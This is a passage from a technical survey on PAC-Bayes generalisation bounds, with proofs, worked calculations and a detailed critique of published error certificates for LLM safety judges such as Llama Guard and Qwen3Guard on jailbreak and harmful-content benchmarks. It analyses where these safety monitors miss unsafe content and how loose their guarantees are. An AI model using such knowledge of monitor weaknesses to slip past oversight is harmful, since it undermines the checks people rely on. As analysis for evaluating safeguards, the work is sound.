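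Alquier gives a short proof that follows work by the mathematician Olivier Catoni. It starts, like the certificate for one fixed classifier, from Hoeffding's inequality. For any fixed $h$ and any $\lambda>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[e^{\lambda(R(h)-r(h))}\right] \le e^{\lambda^2/8n},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_S$ is the average over samples. Since this holds for every $h$, it also holds on average over classifiers drawn from the prior. The prior does not depend on the sample, so we can swap the two averages:

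$$\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\pi}\left[e^{\lambda(R(h)-r(h))}\right] \le e^{\lambda^2/8n}.$$

This moment bound concerns classifiers drawn from the prior, but the team wants a guarantee for the posterior. The next step, called a change of measure, connects them. For any function $f$ of the classifier and any posterior,

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}[f(h)] \le \mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi) + \ln\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\pi}\left[e^{f(h)}\right].$$

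To see why, rewrite the average over the prior as an average over the posterior, with each classifier reweighted by $\pi(h)/\rho(h)$. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

$$\ln\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\pi}\left[e^{f(h)}\right] \ge \ln\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}\left[\frac{\pi(h)}{\rho(h)}e^{f(h)}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}\left[f(h) - \ln\frac{\rho(h)}{\pi(h)}\right],$$

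and the right-hand side is the posterior average of $f$ minus the KL divergence.

Write $R_\rho$ and $r_\rho$ for the true and empirical errors averaged over the posterior. Setting $f(h)=\lambda(R(h)-r(h))$ gives

$$\lambda(R_\rho - r_\rho) \le \mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi) + \ln\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\pi}\left[e^{\lambda(R(h)-r(h))}\right].$$

The last term depends on the sample but not on the posterior. By Markov's inequality, the average inside the logarithm exceeds its mean by a factor of more than $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. The moment bound limits that mean to $e^{\lambda^2/8n}$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all posteriors at once,

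$$R_\rho \le r_\rho + \frac{\lambda}{8n} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{\lambda}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random draw of the sample, the bound holds for all posteriors at once. The team may therefore train on the sample however it likes and pick any posterior.

The one thing it may not do is tune $\lambda$ afterwards. The best value would turn the margin into $\sqrt{(\mathrm{KL}+\ln(1/\delta))/2n}$, but that value depends on the posterior. One remedy is to list several values of $\lambda$ in advance and take a union bound over the list. The McAllester form has no $\lambda$ at all:

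$$R_\rho \le r_\rho + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

McAllester's own version had larger constants. The extra term, $\ln 2\sqrt n$, is 4.1 for 1,000 cases and 7.0 for 300,000.

The proof uses the independence of the cases only in its first step, so other inequalities can replace Hoeffding's when the data are dependent. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026) did this for the successive states of a learning agent in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*. Their margin depends on how quickly the influence of the environment's starting state fades.

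### The tighter form

Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin whether a classifier errs on 2% of cases or on half of them. But counts of rare errors fluctuate less. With 1,000 cases, the standard deviation of the empirical error is 0.4 percentage points at a true error of 2% and 1.6 points at 50%. A tighter bound takes this into account by measuring the gap between $r$ and $R$ as the KL divergence between two biased coins:

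$$\mathrm{kl}(r\|p) = r\ln\frac{r}{p} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-p}.$$

The proof is the same, with $f(h)=n\,\mathrm{kl}(r(h)\|R(h))$. Only the moment bound changes. A classifier with true error $R$ makes exactly $k$ errors with probability $\binom{n}{k}R^k(1-R)^{n-k}$. If it does, $e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(k/n\|R)}$ has the factor $R^k(1-R)^{n-k}$ in its denominator, so $R$ cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(r\|R)}\right] = \sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^k\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)^{n-k}.$$

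Maurer, in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, showed that this expectation is at most $2\sqrt n$, improving on an earlier version by Matthias Seeger. The result is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all posteriors at once,

$$\mathrm{kl}(r_\rho\|R_\rho) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n}.$$

The certificate is the largest $p$ for which $\mathrm{kl}(r_\rho\|p)$ is at most the right-hand side. Finding this $p$ is called inverting the binary KL divergence. No formula gives $p$ directly, but a computer can find it quickly by trial and error.

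The inverted form is never worse than the McAllester form, which follows from it through the inequality $\mathrm{kl}(r\|p)\ge 2(p-r)^2$. The two nearly agree when the error is close to 50% and differ most when the classifier makes no errors on the sample. In that case, if the right-hand side is 0.01, the inverted form bounds the error at 1.0% and the McAllester form bounds it at 7.1%.

Researchers use the McAllester form to see how a bound depends on $n$ and the KL divergence, and the inverted form to compute the certificates they report. They often use looser formulas that are easier to optimise when they train a network by minimising its own bound. Lamb and colleagues compared several bounds for their judges, using a Catoni-style formula that gives the same value as inversion. McAllester's bound was looser than this formula by about 1.5 percentage points on average, and a bound from Thiemann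 and colleagues that is popular for training was looser by about 6.9 points.

### From a random classifier to a fixed one

The averaged error $R_\rho$ is that of a randomised classifier that draws a new $h$ from the posterior for every case. Almost nobody deploys a safety classifier like that, since every decision would require setting up a different network. The posterior can also contain bad classifiers even when $R_\rho$ is low. If $R_\rho$ is 5%, up to a tenth of the posterior could be classifiers that are wrong half the time.

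A majority vote over the posterior is deterministic, and it errs only when classifiers holding at least half of the posterior's weight err. Its error is therefore at most $2R_\rho$. However, this doubles the certified error bound, and the vote still requires running many networks.

Another option is a point-mass posterior, which puts all its weight on one classifier $h$. The KL divergence is then $\ln(1/\pi(h))$, and the bound applies directly to $h$. The prior must give $h$ positive weight, which is possible for classifiers stored with finite precision but not with a Gaussian prior.

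With continuous priors, a team can draw one classifier from the posterior and deploy that one permanently. Alquier proves a bound for this case, known as a disintegrated bound, in which $\ln(\rho(h)/\pi(h))$, computed for the classifier drawn, replaces the KL divergence. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over both the sample and the draw. Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) found that this log ratio varies too much between draws to serve well as a training objective, so they used a different divergence that is the same for every draw. Besides changing the divergence, their bound in kl form adds about 0.002 to the right-hand side with 5,000 cases and $\delta=0.05$. The team has to keep the classifier it draws, because the guarantee no longer holds if it redraws until it gets one it likes.

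### What the prior may depend on

The proof swaps the order of the averages over samples and over the prior, which is valid only if the prior does not depend on the sample. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) calls such a prior "data-free".

If the prior could be chosen after seeing the data, the problem of the thousand fair coins would return. Someone could put both the prior and the posterior on the coin with the most heads. The KL divergence would then be zero, and the bound would be the same as if that coin had been the only one.

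Lamb and colleagues stress that the prior must be independent of the certification sample but need not be independent of the distribution the sample was drawn from, so it may use any other data. A judge that already classifies harmful text well is therefore an excellent centre for a prior. However, if the base model's pretraining data included the certification cases, the prior is no longer independent of them. This is a real possibility with public benchmarks, though Lamb and colleagues know of no such overlap for theirs.

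A team without a good pretrained model can split its data, building the prior on one part and computing the bound on the rest. This improves the prior but reduces $n$. Tasdighi and colleagues used a recursive version of this method, developed by Wu and colleagues in 2024. It splits the data into several parts, and the posterior from each stage becomes the prior for the next. At each stage, the method bounds how much the new predictor's error differs from a fraction of the previous one's. If the two predictors make similar errors, this difference varies less than the error itself and is easier to bound. In experiments on simulated locomotion, the certificates became tighter with more stages.

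There are also two ways to relax the rule. Catoni used a prior that weights each classifier in proportion to its original weight times $e^{-\beta R(h)}$. The theorem allows this prior because it does not depend on the sample. Nobody can compute it, since $R$ is unknown, but Catoni showed how to bound the KL divergence from it using only empirical errors. Dziugaite and Roy later proved that the prior may depend on the certification sample if it is chosen with differential privacy, meaning that replacing one case changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\eta$. The right-hand side of the kl bound then grows by $\eta^2/2+\eta\sqrt{\ln(4/\delta)/2n}$, and its logarithm is slightly larger. With $\eta=0.1$, 1,000 cases and $\delta=0.05$, the two added terms total about 0.01.

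### The description-length bound

Computer files provide a natural prior for point masses. Suppose a fixed program, the decoder, turns strings of bits into classifiers, and no valid string is the beginning of another. Now toss a coin for each bit. The tosses start with the string for $h$, which has $\ell(h)$ bits, with probability $2^{-\ell(h)}$. At most one valid string can match, so these probabilities add up to at most 1, a result called Kraft's inequality. We can therefore use them as prior weights. (A dummy classifier can take whatever weight is left over.) The KL divergence of a point mass on $h$ is then

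$$\ln\frac{1}{\pi(h)} = \ell(h)\ln 2,$$

or about 0.69 nats per bit. If every string had the same length, this would be the ordinary union bound. The advantage is that the team need not decide on a length in advance, and a classifier with a short description gets a tighter certificate.

The decoder adds no bits to the string, because the team fixes it before seeing the sample. Lamb and colleagues include the whole pretrained judge in the decoder, so the string only needs to record what fine-tuning changed. If they choose among $K$ training configurations after looking at the sample, the string must also record the choice, which takes $\log_2 K$ bits, rounded up.

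The full calculation below uses an 80-bit description, 792 labelled cases, 14% empirical error and $\delta=0.05$. Eighty bits can encode one of Lamb and colleagues' smallest updates to an eight-billion-parameter judge, which consists of 32 two-bit numbers and a 16-bit scale.

1. A decoder needs to know where the string ends, so a header states its length. A standard code for whole numbers, Elias δ, takes $6+4+1=11$ bits to write the number 80. The total length is 91 bits.
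2. The KL divergence is $91\times 0.6931=63.08$ nats.
3. The confidence term is $\ln(2\sqrt{792}/0.05)=\ln 1{,}125.7=7.03$.
4. The right-hand side of the kl bound is $(63.08+7.03)/792=0.0885$.
5. It remains to find the largest $p$ with $\mathrm{kl}(0.14\|p)\le 0.0885$. Trying $p=0.30$ gives 0.0703, $p=0.32$ gives 0.0862 and $p=0.33$ gives 0.0947. The solution is $p=0.323$.

With 95% confidence, the true error is at most about 32%. The McAllester form gives a margin of $\sqrt{70.11/1{,}584}=0.210$ and therefore an error bound of 35%. The description contributes 90% of the right-hand side in step 4, and the confidence level contributes very little. Because the posterior is a single classifier, the weighted union bound also applies. Combining it with the kl version of the inequality for one classifier removes the factor $2\sqrt n$ and gives a bound of 31.7%.

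If the description takes a million bits, the header grows to 28 bits and the KL divergence is $1{,}000{,}028\times 0.6931\approx 693{,}167$ nats. Adding 7.03 and dividing by 792 gives 875.2. The McAllester margin is $\sqrt{693{,}174/1{,}584}=20.9$, so the certified upper bound on the error is 2,106%. The inverted form cannot exceed 100%, but it is only about $10^{-442}$ below 100%. The team would need about 7.8 million labelled cases to get the bound back to 32% with the same empirical error.

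### Adding information from formal verification

In all these bounds, the only evidence about the classifier is its errors on sampled cases. Formal verification software can prove that a network gives the same answer for every input in some region, such as a small ball around a test image. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (Walker and Lomuscio, 2024) proposes using such proofs to tighten the bound for a network that does not depend on the certification sample.

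If the network makes no errors in a verified region that contains a known share $p$ of all cases, then $R=(1-p)\,q$, where $q$ is the error rate outside the region, and only $q$ needs a statistical bound. For example, the judge with 60 errors in 1,000 cases had a certificate of 9.9%. If $p$ is 90%, about 100 of those cases lie outside the region, including all 60 errors. Hoeffding's inequality limits $q$ to $60\%+12.2\%=72.2\%$, so $R$ is at most 7.2%. In general, the margin on $R$ is multiplied by about $\sqrt{1-p}$.

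Walker and Lomuscio derive a different formula that is not always valid. They assume in their proof that a verified case contributes nothing to the gap between $R$ and $r$, but a case with zero loss contributes $R$. The formula fails, for instance, for a network that is right on a verified half of all cases and wrong on the other half. With 1,000 cases and $\delta$ set to one in a million, the formula's limit is false for about ten samples in a million. The calculation above avoids this problem.

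A bigger obstacle is that nobody knows $p$. Walker and Lomuscio assume it is known and suggest estimating it with a confidence interval, which would add uncertainty. Small balls around test points may also contain a negligible share of realistic inputs. And the software proves only that the network's answer stays the same, so someone still has to assume that the correct label does too.

### How bounds for networks became non-vacuous

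Researchers applied PAC-Bayes bounds to small networks as early as 2002, but the bounds for deep networks were vacuous until 2017. That year, Dziugaite and Roy obtained error bounds of 16% to 22% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They used a Gaussian posterior and adjusted its centre and spread to minimise the bound. As Alquier explains, this worked partly because stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, tends to find parameters that tolerate a lot of noise without loss of accuracy. They centred the prior on the network's random starting parameters because zero was a poor choice. The bounds were still several times the measured error of about 3%.

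Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021) nearly closed this gap. They trained the prior on one part of the data and computed the bound on the rest. For a network with a test error of about 2% on MNIST, they certified an error of at most 2.79%. However, a prior trained on a large part of the data is already a good classifier, and the remaining data mostly serve to test it, so much of the bound's tightness may come from what is in effect a held-out test.

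Lotfi and colleagues used the description-length approach. In 2022 they compressed trained networks enough to get tight bounds, and in 2024 they extended the method to language models by combining LoRA with training in a random low-dimensional subspace, so that a short string could describe the result. A second paper that year treated individual tokens (words or word fragments), rather than whole documents, as data points, which makes $n$ much larger. These bounds limit how badly a model predicts the next token, which is not a direct measure of safety.

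Such bounds can be non-vacuous but still very loose. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the roughly 10,000 features a model uses rather than by its parameters. For GPT-2 Small, the certified loss is 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing uniformly over the vocabulary and a measured loss of 7.37. For Gemma-2B, a larger model, the certified loss is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for uniform guessing and a measured loss of 6.43. The GPT-2 bound is vacuous with 32,000 calibration examples instead of 200,000.

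Another option is to leave the model unchanged and optimise only its prompt. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) derives non-vacuous bounds for optimised prompts and reports that uninformative priors can fail even for prompts when data are scarce. For example, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a uniform prior over 50-token prompts gives a complexity term of $50\ln 100{,}000=576$ nats. With 792 cases and 14% error, the certified error bound would be roughly 72%. If a prior that favours fluent text reduced the complexity term to 3 nats per token, the bound would fall to roughly 43%.

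The strongest recent results are for small updates to large pretrained models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives lower bounds on the accuracy of models with billions of parameters, fine-tuned on automatically checkable tasks such as mathematics and programming. Across four domains, the bounds are within 6–11% of the fine-tuned models' measured accuracy. They also exceed the base models' accuracy by 9–51%, which certifies that training improved accuracy on new tasks from the same source.

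Zhu and colleagues first had to handle the randomness of a language model's answers. At each step, they add random noise to every token's score and pick the token with the highest total. The noise is distributed so that each token comes up exactly as often as in ordinary sampling. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the model. The noise can count as part of the data because its distribution does not depend on the model. Averaging over several answers per prompt reduces the part of the margin that comes from this randomness.

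The bound penalizes only the final model's complexity, so training can start with a large update, learned by reinforcement learning with no limit on its size. A second model with a very small update then learns to imitate the first, and rounding its few trained numbers saves bits. The result is on average 14,796 times more compressible than the large update and keeps 84–97% of its performance. Training the small update directly by reinforcement learning gave worse rewards and looser bounds.

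Lamb and colleagues' certificates for safety judges use the same principle, but they give an upper limit on error instead of a lower limit on accuracy. In both cases, the base model is part of the decoder, so it doesn't count towards the compressed size. The bounds therefore show that a small change to a network with billions of parameters can be certified with the same data used to make the change. They don't explain why such a network generalises after pretraining.

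## What has been certified for language-model safety judges?

Lamb and colleagues provide the most detailed PAC-Bayes certificates for safety judges. Their description-length method certifies a small update to a guardrail model on the same cases used to train that update, which helps teams with only a few hundred labelled cases.

### The certified distribution

Each certificate holds for one fixed combination of prompt source, generator, system prompt and decoding settings. One of the four benchmarks, Egida, consists of dangerous requests, most wrapped in jailbreaks (text designed to get past a model's refusals). A certificate for Egida covers the kinds of attack in that benchmark, in the same proportions.

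The generator may also be a mixture of models. For the labelled part of Egida, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) collected 100 responses from each of ten open-weight models (*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*). A certificate for the mixture implies little about any one model, because a judge with 10% error over the mixture could be wrong about every response from one model and right about all the others.

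Two of the other benchmarks fit the framework less well. OpenAI Moderation contains 1,680 texts and no responses. Lamb and colleagues describe the texts as prompts sent to OpenAI's API, but according to *ShieldGemma* (2024) they come from CommonCrawl, an archive of web pages, and resemble neither user prompts nor model output. Lamb and colleagues name Mistral-7B as the generator for Aegis 2.0, but *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16,880 of the benchmark's 34,248 items are prompts alone and that another 5,200 contain refusals written by Gemma-2-27B.

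BeaverTails is the closest match because one model, Alpaca-7B, answered all the prompts. Alpaca-7B is a small research model from 2023, so a team that wants a certificate for a current assistant would have to label a sample of that assistant's replies.

### Shrinking an update to 80 bits

Lamb and colleagues' smallest updates build on TinyLoRA, a 2026 method that trains far fewer numbers than standard LoRA. It breaks each frozen weight matrix into simple components and keeps the strongest few. A fixed random matrix mixes these components, and a trained number sets how much of the mixture to add to the original weights. In the most compact version, all the weight matrices in a layer share one trained number. Llama Guard 3 8B has 32 layers, so fine-tuning it this way trains only 32 numbers. The decoder can regenerate the random matrices from a seed.

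After training, Lamb and colleagues round each number to −1, 0 or +1 times a scale. The rounded numbers take two bits each, or 64 bits in total. A separate 16-bit scale for every layer would add 512 bits, for a total of 576. Their variant, LoRA-GT, uses one scale for the whole model, so the total is $64+16=80$ bits. (The seed and the record of which settings they chose add a few more.)

In the earlier example with 792 cases and 14% empirical error, an 80-bit description gave a certificate of 32%, while a 576-bit description would have given 64%. On a sample the size of BeaverTails, the same shortening of the description lowers the certificate by only about one percentage point.

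The choice of scale also matters. If the scale is just large enough to avoid truncating the largest trained number, every number less than a third that size becomes zero. Lamb and colleagues therefore search for a smaller scale, which truncates a few large numbers but preserves more of the small ones. Across 60 adaptors, two-bit rounding raised the error on the certification sample by an average of 12.5 percentage points without the search and 6.5 points with it.

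### Results on four benchmarks

Lamb and colleagues fine-tuned five judges: Llama Guard 3 at 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3Guard at 0.6 billion, 4 billion and 8 billion. The table gives the range over the five judges. Measured error is error on separate test data, and the last column gives the error of a judge that always gives the more common label.

| Benchmark | Certification cases | LoRA-GT certificate | LoRA-GT measured error | Standard LoRA measured error | Trivial judge |
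|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% | 33–36% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% | 31% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% | 41–48% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% | 45% |

The certificate for standard LoRA was 100% in every case. LoRA-XS, a method of intermediate size, had certificates of 96% or more on Egida and 21% to 24% on BeaverTails.

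The size of the judge made little difference to the certificate, which on Egida was 36.7% for the smallest Qwen3Guard and 36.0% for the largest. Lamb and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the adaptation affects how tight a certificate is more than the size of the underlying model does. This is largely because the formula includes the length of the update but not the size of the frozen model. A shorter update does not imply better performance on new cases, since standard LoRA had the lower measured error for all five judges on all four benchmarks even though its descriptions were thousands of times longer.

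A team that wants such a certificate therefore has to accept a less accurate judge. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Safety Monitoring*, an earlier version of the work, describes the loss of performance as minimal, but in the later results LoRA-GT's error rate is between 2.1 and 16.4 percentage points higher than standard LoRA's. The largest gap is for the smaller Llama Guard on Aegis, where the error rises from 11.8% to 28.2%. The comparison slightly favours standard LoRA, because Lamb and colleagues report the LoRA setting with the lowest test error. On BeaverTails, most of the gap was present before rounding, so the gap there comes mainly from training so few parameters.

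### Do the certificates beat a trivial judge?

On BeaverTails, the certified error bounds are clearly lower than the error of a judge that always answers "unsafe". *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that 55.36% of the labels are "unsafe", so such a judge has an error of 44.6%. Even the weakest certificate bounds the error at about half that.

They also do on Aegis, though the class balance is less certain. Human annotators marked 15,012 items unsafe, 10,196 safe and 3,840 as needing caution. If the items needing caution count as safe, as they do in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, the trivial judge's error is between 41% and 48%, depending on how one treats the added refusals.

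*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) lists 1,158 safe and 522 unsafe prompts for OpenAI Moderation, so always answering "safe" has an error of 31.1%. All five certificates are below this, but the weakest is only 0.6 points below, which is less than the 31.1% estimate's standard error of about 1.1 points.

On Egida, the certificates don't show that the judges are more accurate than one that always answers "safe". Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues had three people rate each of 1,000 responses as safe, unsafe or uncertain. Their published counts imply that between 326 and 363 responses received at least two "unsafe" votes, so always answering "safe" would be wrong about 33% to 36% of the time. The certified upper bounds on the judges' error are between 36.0% and 39.5%. The judges' measured errors are at most 20.4%, which leaves little doubt that they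 are much better than a judge that always answers "safe".

An unadapted judge might even get a better certificate on Egida than an adapted one. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 8B, as released, agreed with individual raters 77.67% of the time, excluding "uncertain" ratings. If it disagreed with the labels at the same rate on 792 cases, the bound for a single classifier fixed in advance would limit its error to about 27%. After adaptation, its measured error is 14.3% but its certificate is 38.2%. The comparison is rough because Lamb and colleagues scored their judges against majority votes, not individual ratings. It suggests that with so few cases, adaptation can make a judge more accurate but harder to certify.

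### Certificates for predicted probabilities

Many teams block a response only if the judge considers it unsafe with a probability above some threshold, so they also need to know how good the probabilities are. Lamb and colleagues obtain them from the probabilities that the judge assigns to the output words for each label, rescaled to add up to 1. They then certify the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability $p$ of a label and the outcome $z$, which is 1 if that label is correct and 0 otherwise:

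$$\text{Brier score} = \mathbb{E}\left[(p-z)^2\right].$$

A perfect judge scores 0. One that always predicts 50% scores 0.25, and one that always predicts the true share $q$ of unsafe cases scores $q(1-q)$.

The LoRA-GT certificates are 0.129–0.160 on BeaverTails and 0.142–0.224 on Aegis, where a constant prediction of the unsafe share scores about 0.25. On OpenAI Moderation they are 0.217–0.267, all above the 0.214 that a constant prediction of 31.1% would score. On Egida they are 0.307–0.337, which is worse than always predicting 50%. All these certificates are non-vacuous because they are below 1, but on the two small benchmarks, OpenAI Moderation and Egida, they do not show that the judge's probabilities carry any information.

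The Brier score is the sum of two nonnegative parts. One measures calibration, meaning whether cases with a predicted risk of 80% are unsafe 80% of the time. The other measures how much uncertainty about the label remains once we know the prediction. A certificate for the total therefore also bounds the calibration part. But even the best certificate, 0.129, allows a typical gap of $\sqrt{0.129}$, or 36 percentage points, between predicted and actual frequencies, which is too loose to justify a particular blocking threshold.

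### When does compression stop helping?

Coarser rounding shortens the description but can cause more errors. Lamb and colleagues got the best average certificates with two-bit rounding on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and with four-bit rounding on the two larger benchmarks.

Storing each of an adaptor's 32 trained numbers in two bits instead of four saves 64 bits. With 792 cases and 14% empirical error, this lowers the certificate from 38.5% to 32.3%. The two-bit version remains better unless rounding adds more than about five percentage points to the empirical error. On BeaverTails, the same saving lowers the certificate by only about 0.2 percentage points, so even a slight loss of accuracy outweighs it.

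Lamb and colleagues also prove a general condition. Let $\lambda$ be the value that minimises the bound for the judge before rounding, and let $\delta_n$ be the increase in empirical error that rounding causes. The certificate cannot get worse if

$$\lambda\,\delta_n \le \text{reduction in KL divergence}.$$

For a given empirical error and complexity, $\lambda$ grows roughly as $\sqrt n$. With 100 times as many cases, offsetting the same increase in error therefore requires about ten times as large a reduction in complexity.

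### Are the examples independent?

The bound wrongly treats the 300,567 BeaverTails cases as independent draws. According to Ji and colleagues, the full dataset of 333,963 rows contains 99,734 different prompt–response pairs from only 16,851 prompts. Each pair appears 3.34 times on average, with labels from different annotators, and each prompt accounts for about 20 rows. A judge that misreads one prompt may get all of its rows wrong.

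One remedy is to count each prompt as a single case and use the judge's average error over its rows, much as Farid and colleagues counted a whole flight as one case. If the certification sample contains about 15,000 prompts and the empirical error stays about the same, the certified error bounds rise from 17–23% to roughly 20–28%. These are still far below the trivial judge's 45%, so the main result still holds, but the margins Lamb and colleagues report for BeaverTails are too small.

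Repetition is a smaller problem in Egida. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues drew the 1,000 responses at random from a pool of 61,830 prompts, built by applying 20 attack templates to 2,949 base questions. The sample should contain about 850 different base questions. A certificate for new responses to prompts from this pool does not require every question to be different. A guarantee for questions outside the pool would also require assuming that they come from the same source as the 2,949.

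### Could the frozen judge have seen the data?

If the frozen judge's developers had trained it on the certification cases, it might already have memorised some labels. A short update could then produce a low empirical error that does not carry over to new cases, and in the certificate the low error would appear to come from the simplicity of the update.

Publication dates only partly settle whether the judges were trained on benchmark data. BeaverTails appeared in 2023 and Llama Guard 3 in 2024, so Meta could have used BeaverTails for training. Qwen3Guard followed in 2025, after all four benchmarks were public. Ghosh and colleagues note that Meta has not released Llama Guard's training data, so outsiders can't check it for overlap with the benchmarks.

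Llama Guard 3 on Egida is the clearest case of a judge tested on labels it had not seen in training, because Egida's human labels only appeared in 2025. But the base questions came from nine older public datasets, so the model may have seen the questions, though not the labelled responses. Testing on new cases collected after the judge's release would remove this doubt.

The wording of the judge's prompt can also carry information about the sample. The prompt is part of the decoder, so if a team adjusts its wording to reduce errors on the sample, the description has to include that choice. The description doesn't have to include a learning rate chosen after looking at the sample, because the decoder doesn't need it to rebuild the judge.

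### What do noisy labels do to the guarantee?

Lamb and colleagues assume that each case has one correct label. In BeaverTails, annotators agree on only 81.68% of safety labels, so the same question-answer pair can receive different labels. The bound can still hold, but it limits how often the judge disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator.

Suppose each pair does have a correct label and annotators independently get it wrong with probability $e$. Two of them then agree with probability $(1-e)^2+e^2$, which equals 81.68% if $e$ is about 10%. A perfect judge would therefore have a measured error of 10%. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators', then

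$$\text{measured error} = e + (1-2e)\times\text{error against the correct labels}.$$

The best BeaverTails certificate, 16.9%, would then correspond to an error of about 8% against the correct labels. However, a judge trained on these annotators may learn their mistakes. In the worst case, the annotators' error rate adds to the certified rate, and the certificate guarantees only that the error is at most 27%.

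Egida's labels depend on only five people, all members of Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' own team. Three of them rated each response, although Lamb and colleagues describe a majority vote among five. All three agreed on 726 of the 1,000 responses. The raters also differed in strictness. One called 29% of responses unsafe and another 41%, though they did not all rate the same responses.

The benchmarks also define "unsafe" differently. In BeaverTails, a harmful question followed by a refusal can be labeled safe, because annotators judge whether the answer removes the risk. *CourtGuard* (2026), which introduces a judge that applies a written policy, attributes most label flips in a BeaverTails subset to this rule and to differences between the two sets of harm categories. For Aegis, Lamb and colleagues count a conversation as unsafe if either the prompt or the response is unsafe, so the same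 exchange would be unsafe. A judge certified on one benchmark could be systematically wrong by the rules of the other.

### Certificates for prompts and probes

Teams can also adapt a model by changing its prompt. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) applied PAC-Bayes bounds to prompts that turn a vision-language model into an image classifier. With a language model as the prior, fluent prompts incurred a smaller complexity penalty than arbitrary strings, and the bounds were often within a few percentage points of the test error. This was an early use of the approach that Lamb and colleagues apply to judges.

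According to *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, a team can also use unlabelled text to choose the prior. Lamb and colleagues' framework covers prompts too. A prompt written without looking at the certification sample adds no bits, while one whose tokens are chosen freely from a vocabulary of 100,000 adds about 17 bits per token. An 80-bit update therefore adds about as many bits as five freely chosen tokens.

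The same bit-counting works for linear probes. For a probe that uses ten of a model's 4,096 activations, recording which ten takes 98 bits, the ten weights and a constant term take 44 bits at four bits each, and a shared scale takes 16 bits. With 792 cases and 14% empirical error, this 158-bit description certifies an error rate of at most about 40%. The VC bound for the same probe, accounting for the search for the best ten inputs, is 56% with Vapnik's sharper constant and vacuous with the constant 8.

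## Can a bound limit missed dangers separately from false alarms?

The certificates for language-model judges limit only total error. On BeaverTails, where more than half of the labels are "unsafe", a judge cannot have a very low total error without catching most of the unsafe cases. But when unsafe cases are rare, a classifier can miss all of them and still have a very low total error. If 0.1% of cases are unsafe, a classifier that labels everything safe has a true error of only 0.1%, which satisfies even a certificate of "error at most 0.1%".

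A limit on total error does imply a limit on the miss rate, because missed dangers are only part of all errors:

$$\text{miss rate} \le \frac{R}{\text{share unsafe}}.$$

For the drone, dividing the certified error of 12.8% by the crash rate of 25.3% gives an upper limit of 51% on the miss rate. For the judge with the best BeaverTails certificate, the limit is 31%. If only 0.1% of cases are unsafe, a team that wants to show a miss rate of at most 10% needs a certified error of at most 0.01%, including false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of safe cases exceeds that error limit by a factor of about 100, even if it catches every danger.

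### Counting only the unsafe cases

The miss rate is the error rate over the distribution of unsafe cases. The unsafe cases in an i.i.d. sample are independent draws from that distribution, so the earlier bounds apply to the miss rate if we use only those cases and replace $n$ with their number, $n_1$.

If 0.1% of cases are unsafe, a sample of 100,000 contains about 100 unsafe ones. For a classifier fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.4 percentage points on the total error and 12.2 points on the miss rate. Adding another million safe cases would not reduce the miss-rate margin.

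The same substitution works for PAC-Bayes bounds. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all posteriors at once,

$$\mathrm{kl}(\text{miss rate on sample}\,\|\,\text{true miss rate}) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt{n_1}}{\delta}}{n_1}.$$

The posterior may depend on the safe cases too, so a team can train on the whole sample. But the complexity penalty is now spread over fewer cases. In the earlier example, a judge with an 80-bit description and 14% error on 792 cases had a certified error of 32%. If a third of those cases are unsafe and the judge misses 14% of them, the certified miss rate is about 48%. (To certify the false alarm rate as well, the team would give each certificate half of the allowed failure probability.)

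Since only $n_1$ matters, the sample need not contain unsafe cases at their natural frequency. A team can collect 1,000 unsafe cases and 1,000 safe ones separately. The certificate also stays valid if unsafe cases become more or less common, as long as they still come from the same distribution. But the collected cases have to be representative, because a team that gathers only obvious attacks certifies the miss rate only for obvious attacks.

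### A best predictor that never raises an alarm

Training can cause the same problem as certification, because a predictor trained to minimise total error tends to favour the more common outcome. Farid and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example in which a robot observes a number $o$, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, but not a second number $\epsilon$ from the same range. The robot fails if $o+\epsilon$ is at least some threshold $c$.

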